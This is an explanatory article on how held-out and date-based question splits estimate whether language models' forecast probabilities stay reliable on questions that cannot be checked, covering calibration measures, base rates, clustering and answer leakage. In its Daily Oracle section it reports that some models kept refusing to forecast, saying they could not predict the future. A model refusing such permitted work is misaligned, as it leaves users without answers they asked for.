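# Held-out question splits as tests of AI forecasts on questions that cannot be checked

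## Checkable and uncheckable questions, and how a held-out split is scored

To test whether a language model gives good probabilities, researchers ask it hundreds or thousands of questions and compare its forecasts with the answers. They either wait for the answers or pick questions whose answers are already known but aren't in the model's training data. Many of the questions on which people would most like a probability are never answered. A held-out question split uses questions that do have answers to estimate how much worse a model's probabilities might be on questions that don't.

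Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain in Montreal next Saturday and whether pandemics will kill more than 100 million people over the next hundred years. The model answers both in the same format, with probabilities of perhaps 20% and 35%. By Sunday, anyone with a weather record can grade the rain forecast, but grading the pandemic forecast will take much longer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses pandemic deaths over the next century as its example of a question that stays open "during our lifetimes".

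The rain question is *resolvable*, meaning that its answer becomes known, by agreed criteria, within the time of the evaluation. The pandemic question is *unresolvable*, meaning that its answer will not become known in time to grade the forecast. Some unresolvable questions are never answered. Whether a question is resolvable also depends on the evaluation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as a sample query, which is unresolvable for a study that reports in 2026 but resolvable for one that reports after that date.

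A good record on resolvable questions doesn't by itself show that a model's forecasts on other questions are reliable. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions about weather and elections, and the claims it put at 80% came true 80% of the time. That agreement depends on the questions as well as the model. Afrin and Shihab (2026) study language models that grade other models' answers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, they describe this kind of agreement as "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". They also prove that if a forecaster has answers for one kind of question but only the questions for another, no procedure can guarantee accurate probabilities on the unanswered kind without assuming something about how questions and answers relate there. For some pairs of worlds that look identical to the forecaster, every procedure is off by at least 25 percentage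 points in one of the two. Suppose, for instance, that 25% of the unanswered claims are true in one world and 75% in the other, and nothing observable differs. A forecaster who says 50% is off by 25 points in both worlds, and any other number is off by more in one of them.

So anyone who uses a model's probabilities on unresolvable questions assumes that their reliability carries over from questions that can be checked. This assumption is especially important to designers of "Scientist AI". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system without goals of its own, whose core only estimates the probability that statements are true. These include statements whose truth nobody observes, such as that a claim in a document is correct or that releasing an answer would cause harm. They treat the carry-over from observed to unobserved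 statements as a premise for engineers to test, and do not claim to have proved it.

### Why a question goes without an answer

The most obvious reason a question cannot be checked is that its answer is due far in the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and concluded that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

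Other questions depend on a condition that never comes about. Karger and colleagues discuss the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023 if the United States doubles its funding for the World Health Organization. If the funding doesn't double, the forecast can't be scored. Counterfactual questions, such as how many lives a mask mandate saved, are even harder to check because one side of the comparison never happens. Karger and colleagues warn against trying to answer them with a pair of conditional questions, one about deaths if there is a mandate and one about deaths if there isn't. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives could still correctly predict more deaths if there is a mandate.

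Some questions cannot be checked because they have no agreed criterion. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) give the example "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" in *CruxBench*, a benchmark on which language models write forecasting questions. Much smaller flaws can also make a question uncheckable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for screening draft questions, which covers flaws such as a missing time zone or a threshold that leaves unclear whether exactly 50% counts. Other questions have an answer that the grader cannot observe, such as what a person intends or what an AI system internally believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can therefore train a system by rewarding true answers only about things they can observe.

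Dai and colleagues provide a rare count of why questions go unresolved in practice. They had eight language models write questions meant to resolve within a 30-day window, and had another model look up the answers in news articles. Of 50 questions that it could not settle, half needed data that was unavailable or too fine-grained, such as one company's revenue on one day. Another 32% concerned events that nobody reliably records, and 18% concerned events or data releases outside the window. These are mostly failures of record-keeping over a month, so they are weak evidence about questions on pandemics over a century. But one of their examples shows that whether a question gets an answer can depend on what the answer is. The question was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of TIME magazine in a given period. Finding two such covers settles it as Yes, whereas settling it as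 No requires checking every cover in the period.

### Calibration, Brier score and AUC

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: claims given 70% come true about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability, take the distance in each bin between the average forecast and the share that came true, and average the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

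$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar p_k - \bar o_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in bin $k$, $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $\bar p_k$ is the average forecast in the bin, and $\bar o_k$ is the share of the bin's forecast events that happened.

The *Brier score* works on single forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

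$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25.

*AUC* measures only how well a forecaster ranks claims. It is the chance that the forecaster gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and prices can be read as probabilities. On the 293 questions in CruxBench, its prices had an AUC of 0.894, and the strongest model tested on the same task, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, had an AUC of 0.727.

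These measures can disagree. Halving every probability a model gives would ruin its calibration but not change its AUC, because the claims stay in the same order. Afrin and Shihab state the general rule that no strictly increasing adjustment of the probabilities changes AUC. An unchanged AUC on new questions is therefore no evidence that the model's probabilities are still usable.

Good calibration doesn't imply useful forecasts either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask, for each, whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts came true, so this forecaster has a worse ECE (about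 one percentage point, against zero) but a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). The two measures can also rank forecasters differently on real data. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. On these, the model Llama-4-Scout had a slightly better ECE than the market's own prices (0.060 against 0.069) and a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187).

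### Running the split

With these measures in hand, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Collect questions with known answers and choose a feature on which unresolvable questions probably differ from them. The usual choices are date, subject area, difficulty and time to resolution.
2. Draw a line on that feature and set aside every question on the far side, with its answer hidden. This is the held-out group. The difference between the two sides is the *proxy shift*: it stands in for the difference between resolvable and unresolvable questions (how well it does so is a separate matter).
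3. From the near side, draw a random sample and hide its answers too. This is the random control.
4. Fit the forecaster on everything that remains.
5. Freeze it, collect its forecasts on the held-out group and the control, and score both.
6. Subtract the control's error from the held-out group's error.

"Fit" in step 4 can mean retraining the model, but often it means only *recalibration*, a small correction that maps raw probabilities to better ones. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every forecast by one number $T$. With $T = 2$, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (odds of 2 to 1), which helps an overconfident model. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can raise or lower all forecasts together.

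The result of step 6 is the *transfer gap*. Write $E(f, S)$ for the error of the fitted forecaster $f$ on a set of questions $S$, $H$ for the held-out group and $C$ for the random control:

$$G = E(f, H) - E(f, C)$$

Suppose that, among forecasts of 80%, 78% come true in the random control and 65% in the held-out group. The forecaster is off by 2 points on the control and 15 on the held-out group, so 13 of the 15 points are due to the shift. The other 2 would have appeared on any fresh questions, even ones exactly like those used for fitting, and without a control the experimenter would have attributed them to the shift too. The sign of each error also matters. If 82% had come true in the control, its error would still be 2 points in size and the difference between the error sizes would still be 13, but the share of forecasts that came true would have fallen by 17 points between the control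 and the held-out group.

The control works only if it plays no part in fitting or choosing the recalibration method. An experimenter who tries five methods and keeps the one that does best on the control has in effect fitted to it, so the control's error will be too small. Afrin and Shihab use separate questions for fitting, auditing and testing, and their analysis script checks that no answer used to predict failure is also counted in the outcome.

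The control should also be about as large as the held-out group, at least when the error measure is ECE. ECE averages absolute distances, so chance deviations never cancel. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 25 forecasts at 80% will typically show an error of about 6 points in that bin by chance, compared with about 1.6 points with 400 forecasts. Comparing a small held-out group with a large control would therefore show a transfer gap of several points where none exists.

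### Where a gap can come from

The mildest explanation for those 13 points is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of questions changes but the relation between question and answer stays fixed. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the standard definition as $P_s(X) \neq P_t(X)$ but $P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the question, $Y$ is its answer, and the subscripts $s$ and $t$ refer to the source and target groups.

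This could produce the numbers above. Suppose the forecaster says 80% on two sorts of question, and 80% of the claims come true where there is plenty of news coverage but only 60% where coverage is thin. If 90% of the control's questions have plenty of coverage, then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of its claims come true. If only 25% of the held-out questions have plenty of coverage, then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65% come true. The rates for each sort of question are the same in both sets. The forecaster is overconfident where coverage is thin, but the control has too few such questions for this to show.

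In this benign case, the control can be reweighted to predict the 65%. Each kind of question gets a weight equal to its share among the held-out questions divided by its share in the control, which is 7.5 for thinly covered questions and 0.28 for well-covered ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights of this kind recover the target group's Brier score, or any other average loss, whenever the shift is purely covariate. However, weighting makes the estimate less precise. Among 100 control forecasts at 80%, ten would carry three quarters of the total weight, and the sample would be about as informative as 18 equally weighted forecasts. Weighting also can't correct for differences in the feature used to make the split, because the control by construction has no questions from the held-out side.

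Covariate shift doesn't have to hurt calibration. Dong and colleagues show that calibration carries over exactly when, at each level of confidence, the average true chance of the event is the same in both groups. In their example, both the true chance and the forecast depend only on how far an input lies from zero. Moving most of the inputs from the left of zero to the right changes the mix, but wherever the forecast is 75%, the true chance is still 50%. The forecaster is therefore wrong by the same 25 points in both groups, and the transfer gap is zero.

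The worse possibility is that the relation between question and answer changes too. The TIME covers are a small example. If Yes answers get recorded and No answers tend not to, then among questions that look alike, the unanswered ones will have a larger share of Noes, and no weighting of the answered ones can recover the right frequency. A held-out split can reveal such a change between its two groups because the experimenter has the answers to both, but nobody can make that check on real unresolvable questions.

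### Base rates

The raw Brier score is a poor error measure for step 6 because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims in a group that come true. A forecaster that knows only the base rate $b$, and gives it as the answer to every question, has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 when half the claims come true and 0.0475 when 5% do. Judged by these scores, the forecaster would seem about five times better on rare events, though it used no information about any single question in either group.

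Paleka and colleagues show how far this distorts rankings with an example of 100 questions, 50 with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but has a modest edge on the 50% questions (0.15 instead of 0.25) averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

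Held-out groups will often have a different base rate from the control, so a raw Brier gap mixes a change in the forecaster's performance with a change in the questions. The remedy is a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, write it as

$$\text{BS} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$$

With the same bins as before, and $\bar o$ for the base rate of the whole group, the three terms are

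$$\text{REL} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k - \bar o_k)^2, \quad \text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2, \quad \text{UNC} = \bar o(1 - \bar o)$$

Reliability (REL) measures calibration, and lower is better. Resolution (RES) measures how well the forecasts sort claims into groups that come true at different rates, and higher is better. (This sense of "resolution" is unrelated to a question "resolving".) Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the questions. The identity is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal, and otherwise leaves a small remainder. Yang and colleagues equate the reliability term with ECE, which is roughly right, but Murphy's term squares the distances, while ECE uses their absolute values.

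The following invented case extends the worked example to whole groups of 200 questions, with a forecaster who only ever says 80% or 20%.

| | Random control | Held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 80% (came true) | 100 (78) | 20 (13) |
| Forecasts of 20% (came true) | 100 (22) | 180 (9) |
| Base rate | 50% | 11% |
| Brier score | 0.172 | 0.088 |
| Reliability | 0.0004 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.078 | 0.032 |
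| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.098 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The forecaster's raw Brier score is about twice as good on the held-out group, even though its calibration is much worse. Claims it puts at 80% come true 65% of the time, claims it puts at 20% come true only 5% of the time, and the reliability term is 56 times larger than in the control group. The better score comes entirely from lower uncertainty. Resolution is also lower, but it can never exceed uncertainty, which shrinks when the base rate is lopsided. Resolution is 31% of uncertainty in the control group and 33% in the held-out group, which fits the unchanged AUC. The forecaster ranks held-out claims as well as it ranks control claims, but the probabilities it gives them are consistently too high.

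A difference in base rates can therefore be more than a nuisance. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least the distance between the average forecast and the base rate. In the held-out group above, the average forecast is 26% and the base rate is 11%, and this 15-point gap accounts for the whole ECE. If the average forecast had fallen to match the base rate, the lower bound would have been zero, but the forecasts could still have been poorly calibrated. Two groups can have the same forecasts and the same base rate, yet one can be perfectly calibrated while the other is off by 50 points.

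A quicker correction is to subtract the model's Brier score from that of the constant base-rate forecast on the same group. The uncertainty term cancels and leaves resolution minus reliability, which in the table falls from 0.078 to 0.010. Li and colleagues use this comparison on resolved Polymarket questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 0.234 there. That is worse than the 0.216 of the constant forecast, which doesn't depend on the content of the questions, though slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question.

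### Error bars when questions are related

A transfer gap is the difference between two noisy estimates. If each group has 100 forecasts of 80% and all the questions are independent, the 13-point gap has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, which just excludes zero. Four times as many forecasts would halve the width of the interval.

Forecasting questions are seldom independent, however. Yang and colleagues collected events that contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, an average of 53 per event. One Federal Reserve meeting can produce questions about both a quarter-point cut and a half-point cut. Dai and colleagues remove such near-duplicates before scoring. In the conclave, a single vote decides all 100 questions. Counting related questions as separate evidence makes the error bars too narrow. When questions come in clusters of $m$ whose forecast errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the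 variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 100 forecasts in each group came from 20 events with five questions apiece, and $\rho$ were 0.5, the variance would triple. The interval would widen to about 21 points either way, and the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The standard fix is a *cluster bootstrap*. The analyst randomly draws whole events with replacement, as many as the original data contains, keeps all of each event's questions, and recomputes the gap. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The experimenter should also keep each event's questions together when dividing the data in step 2 and drawing the control in step 3. If the quarter-point question goes into the fitting data and the half-point question into the held-out group, the forecaster may already have learned most of the answer to the held-out question.

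Data sometimes cluster in two ways at once. Afrin and Shihab resample both models and subject areas, because the 448 transfers between areas in their main experiment come from only eight models and eight areas. Li and colleagues resample single markets. Clustering probably matters less in their data, since they drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 and so got fewer near-duplicates, but their intervals may still be somewhat too narrow.

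Clustering questions by event misses some of the correlation between them. Paleka and colleagues note that the 2024 US presidential election affected a large share of the political and economic questions that resolved in 2025, and that COVID-19 affected nearly every question of its time. A forecaster who guessed one such outcome correctly would look good on hundreds of questions that no list of events would group together. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several separate periods, changing both the date from which the model forecasts and the dates on which the questions resolve, so that no single surprise affects every evaluation.

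## Splits by date around a model's knowledge cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its *knowledge cutoff*. If the text ends in April, it cannot contain the result of an election in June. The model has to forecast that result as it would for next year's election, but the experimenter already knows who won and can grade the forecast at once. A *temporal holdout* divides questions by date and holds out those that resolve after the cutoff.

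The experimenter has to know the model's cutoff, which developers don't always publish. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, starts its test period on 1 March 2026. It checks this date against each model's stated cutoff (16 February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) or, in most cases without one, against the model's release date. The release date is a cautious substitute because training ends before release, but it excludes usable questions that resolved between the real cutoff and the release.

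Temporal holdouts come in three forms. A *static set* is a fixed set of questions split once at the cutoff, which gives one score for each side. A *stream* adds new questions every day or month, so the scores show when accuracy falls and how fast. A *live benchmark* collects forecasts before the outcomes exist.

The first two forms have trouble with the random control. If the control and fitting questions resolved before the cutoff, the model may have memorized their answers. Suppose it recalls most of the answers, gives them a probability of 95%, and is right 95% of the time. A recalibration fitted to these questions will leave 95% unchanged, even though a 95% forecast after the cutoff may be a guess. The transfer gap then measures the difference between recall and forecasting. To measure how forecasting itself holds up, an experimenter could draw every group from after the cutoff, for instance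 taking the fitting questions and the control from the first three months and the held-out group from the next three.

### Fixed sets divided at the cutoff

Li and colleagues divided their 3,000 Polymarket questions into those that resolved by the end of 2024 and those that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. All four Claude models they tested scored slightly better on the later group. Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score, for example, was 0.211 on the earlier group and 0.183 on the later one.

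The later group starts before the listed cutoffs of three of those four models, so only Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, gives a clean comparison. Li and colleagues count both groups as unseen for two Qwen2.5 models, whose training text ends around October 2023. These models also did better on the later group, by 0.030 and 0.021, which suggests that its questions were easier. Opus 4.1 improved by a similar amount, 0.028, so after allowing for the easier questions, crossing the cutoff doesn't seem to have made its forecasts worse.

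The model may have gained little from memory on questions from before the cutoff, so it had little advantage to lose on later ones. The models received only the question, with no news, and a score of 0.211 on the earlier questions is much worse than a model that remembered the answers would get. If it had confidently recalled half of them and forecast 50% on the rest, it would have scored about 0.125.

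Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, also found small differences. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions of several types. On multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would work, the four models with questions on both sides of their cutoffs scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower after the cutoff. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. But the models answered only 48–53% of those yes-or-no questions correctly on either side, while always answering No would have scored 57%. A forecaster who guesses on both sides has a transfer gap of zero, so the gap means little unless it is reported with the score.

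### Daily Oracle and newer curves

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, trace this line of work to a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that a language model gets worse at predicting words in texts written after its training period. A later benchmark, FreshBench, applied the idea to forecasting, using 2,769 questions from the site Good Judgment Open. Accuracy on it fluctuated a lot, and Dai, Teehan and Ren argue that questions from such sites are too few and too unevenly spread over time to show a trend.

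Their own benchmark, Daily Oracle, gets its questions from the news. For each day, the pipeline picks six articles from five US outlets, three at random and three on hot topics. A language model summarises the new events in each article, then writes two true/false questions, one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No, and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. A model then scores each question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknowable before the article appeared, and the pipeline keeps questions that score at least 13 out of 14. One question is who will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024. The study used 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024.

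Over those five years, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. Dai, Teehan and Ren report these falls relative to the starting level, as 21.55% and 11.33%. In percentage points, they are about 14 and 7. Guessing would score 50% on true/false questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions, so by the end the average model was barely better than guessing on true/false questions.

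Much of the fall in accuracy came before the cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, went from 81% on true/false questions in 2020 to 74% in 2023, and then to 64% in 2024. GPT-4's decline on multiple-choice questions steepened from about 4% per year before its cutoff to 19% per year after it, but its decline on true/false questions slowed from 6% to 2%. Across the five models with known cutoffs and the two question formats, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons and milder in four.

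Refusals also exaggerate the fall in accuracy, because some models kept answering that they could not predict the future, and these answers counted as wrong. Mixtral-8x7B ended at 36% on true/false questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Leaving out Mixtral and the smaller Mistral-7B reduces the average true/false fall between 2020 and 2024 from 12 points to 9.5. Daily Oracle scores only whether an answer was right, so it can't show whether stated probabilities became less reliable.

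Most surprisingly, accuracy still fell on later questions when the models could look things up. A search program gave them the five most relevant news articles from before the resolution date, which often raised accuracy, especially when the articles were recent. Dai, Teehan and Ren then gave the models the article from which each question had been written. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did somewhat worse on later questions. Missing facts can't explain that, because the article contained the answer. Dai, Teehan and Ren attribute the decline to outdated internal representations of language, although later questions may also have been harder to read or worse written.

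These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, but some newer curves also slope downward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested models on questions from news articles of May to August 2025 and found that accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from month to month. But four months is a short period, and a single month of hard questions could account for much of the slope.

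*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed curves for models released in 2026. For each month, it has 200 four-option questions about financial facts first made public that month, such as an interest rate decision. These questions test recall rather than forecasting, so they show where a model's knowledge ends. The paper fits a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to each model's monthly scores. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores start to decline in October 2025 and reach the low plateau in June 2026, the month its developer gives as the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores also reach their low plateau in June 2026, four months after its stated cutoff. A split at the stated cutoff will therefore put some poorly known events in the earlier set and, for some models, partly known events in the later set.

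### Forecasts collected before the outcome exists

A live benchmark asks about events that have not happened when the system answers, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff date, and the system can search the web freely without finding the outcome. Scoring has to wait until the outcomes are known. A live benchmark also has no near side to compare with, so it can't produce a transfer gap by itself. Its organisers usually compare AI systems with human forecasters instead.

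ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from templates filled in with public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The human baseline is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

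In July 2026 the organisers announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for up-to-date information. Its score ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, a first for any AI system. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These values are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

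The human forecasters made their predictions in 2024 and never saw the questions that the 2026 systems answered. To compare the two groups, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical extrapolation that, by its own account, "grows less reliable over time". It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its description of the human baseline is specific and mostly matches the institute's caveats.

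For uncheckable questions, another objection from Good Judgment, that models may copy market prices, matters more. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It is unclear how much the current leaders also rely on prices. To the extent that they do, their scores on market questions partly measure traders' skill. Most questions that never resolve have no price to copy, because a market has to pay out eventually.

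FutureEval, a tournament series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the problem of an old human baseline. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them during the same months. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organisers combined the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast. They chose these bots by their scores on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck in the selection would not affect the comparison with humans.

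The gap between the professionals and the bot team has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. FutureEval and ForecastBench are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as very good humans, even when nobody could have known the answers.

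### Why scores fall after a cutoff

A fall in scores after the cutoff is easy to read as the price of not having seen the answers. It can also come from stale knowledge, harder questions or the way the items were written. (Leaked answers can produce a fall too, by inflating the scores before it.)

The cleanest evidence for stale knowledge comes from an experiment with small models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of web text and tested it on every other year. To allow for some years being harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

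$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Here $L(s,t)$ is the prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$. The excess error grew smoothly with the distance between the two years and was larger when the training year came first, as it does whenever a language model forecasts. The test measures how well a model predicts words, so it is unclear how far these results apply to probabilities about events.

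A model can also know less about events in the years before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. It suggests that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which would also fit the early declines in Daily Oracle.

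Forecasts can get worse after a model's knowledge cutoff because the later questions are harder, not because the model can no longer recall the answers. Li, Wan and colleagues asked models to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 companies from memory and, separately, to forecast them from financial data available on the day before the quarter began. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the figures published before its knowledge cutoff and 31% of those published afterwards. Its average forecasting error also roughly doubled, from 0.14% to 0.30% of the share price. But the error of an older control model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose by slightly more on the same questions, and simple baselines computed from past data also got worse, so the later quarters were harder to predict. After the control's change was subtracted, none of the four models tested showed a significant loss in forecasting accuracy.

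The same correction doesn't remove every fall. When the four models sorted 30 US assets by expected return, the correlation between their rankings and the actual returns fell by 0.33 more than the control's did. In China the extra fall was only 0.05, which could easily be chance. A plausible reason for the US result is that the models remembered price movements, although the later period was only three months long for three of the four models.

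Human forecasters can also serve as the control. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared early forecasts by the Metaculus community on questions from before and after models' cutoffs and found nearly equal Brier scores, 0.232 and 0.243. The models' scores rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on the same two groups, so harder questions can explain only a small part of that increase.

Whether scores fall after the cutoff can depend on how the questions are worded. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues instead blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers, the three models they tested did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.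 Those declines are small, but abstracts from an earlier set of papers gave declines of 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewording also changed the result for questions about dated events from Wikipedia. GPT-4's score fell 1.0 point after its cutoff on the original wording but rose 2.8 points when a language model had rephrased the questions without changing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that rewriting a text makes it harder for a model to recognise. They tested this on a model whose training data is public, using 40 papers known to be in that data and a method that estimates which training documents most influence an answer. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents 77.5% of the time for the fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 17.5% for the rewritten problems. They therefore warn that a flat curve does not show that a model never saw the material.

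None of these items is a forecast. Daily Oracle does show a decline, even though a language model wrote its questions, probably because each question asks for a fact stated in a news article. A model that remembers the event can answer directly, whereas remembering a theorem helps only a little with a five-step derivation. Scores can also drift over periods that don't cross a cutoff. Thomas and colleagues found that on data from later years, GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at predicting scientific citations and better at answering questions about the news. Both datasets end before 2026, and so before the model's stated cutoff.

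### Unseen answers to ordinary questions

Questions in a temporal holdout resemble uncheckable questions in one respect: the model cannot have seen the answers in training. This is worth testing because if a model looks accurate only when it can recall outcomes, that accuracy is no reason to trust its forecasts on questions that cannot be checked.

In most other ways the held-out questions are ordinary, each with an agreed criterion and an outcome that somebody recorded, usually within months. Daily Oracle selects especially strongly for recorded outcomes because each question starts from an event that made the news, and Dai, Teehan and Ren acknowledge that it overlooks possible events that never happen. None of its questions depends on a condition that was never met, or concerns a counterfactual or someone's private intentions. Even a perfect score after the cutoff would not show how well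 the same model estimates the number of lives a mask mandate saved.

The split also adds a handicap that many unresolvable questions don't have. A model asked about a mask mandate from 2021 may have been trained on nearly everything written on the subject and lack only the answer, which nobody has. A model asked about an event eight months after its cutoff also lacks eight months of background. If its accuracy falls for that reason, the transfer gap overstates the difficulty of the mandate question in that respect. Supplying recent news reduces the handicap, but the Daily Oracle results suggest that it doesn't remove it.

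## Leaked answers and the limits of date-based splits

In a *backtest*, a model forecasts as of some past date, on questions whose outcomes the experimenter already knows. The scores measure forecasting only if the model has no access to those outcomes. *Leakage* is information about an outcome that reaches the model even though the test assumes it doesn't.

Memorised answers in the random control make a transfer gap too large, as the previous section explained, and answers that leak into the held-out group make it too small. Either error makes the gap a worse guide to how the model would do on unresolvable questions, which have no known answers to leak. Answers can leak through the model's training text, the pages it retrieves, the data in the prompt, and the choice of questions.

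### Answers in the model's memory

Training text can leak an answer without containing the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the model's training text runs into 2024, it probably includes reports of the outcome and later economic commentary, and either can change the model's probability.

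*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested whether models can ignore what they learned after the forecast date when told to. The prompt told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They answered about 470 questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which some 200 resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after all the cutoffs. If the models had followed the instruction, they should have scored about equally on the two groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

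The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much more about elections and wars than about company figures. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, which they had not done by the date in the prompt.

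The remaining gap was larger for the three models that developers had trained to reason at length than for the other six (0.086 against 0.064), even though almost 99% of those three models' written reasoning didn't mention later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

Comparing two models helps to rule out harder questions as the explanation. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen (0.23 and 0.21). However, DeepSeek's training text also covered the ordinary news leading up to each outcome, so the difference of 0.068 reflects the combined value of the answers and that background.

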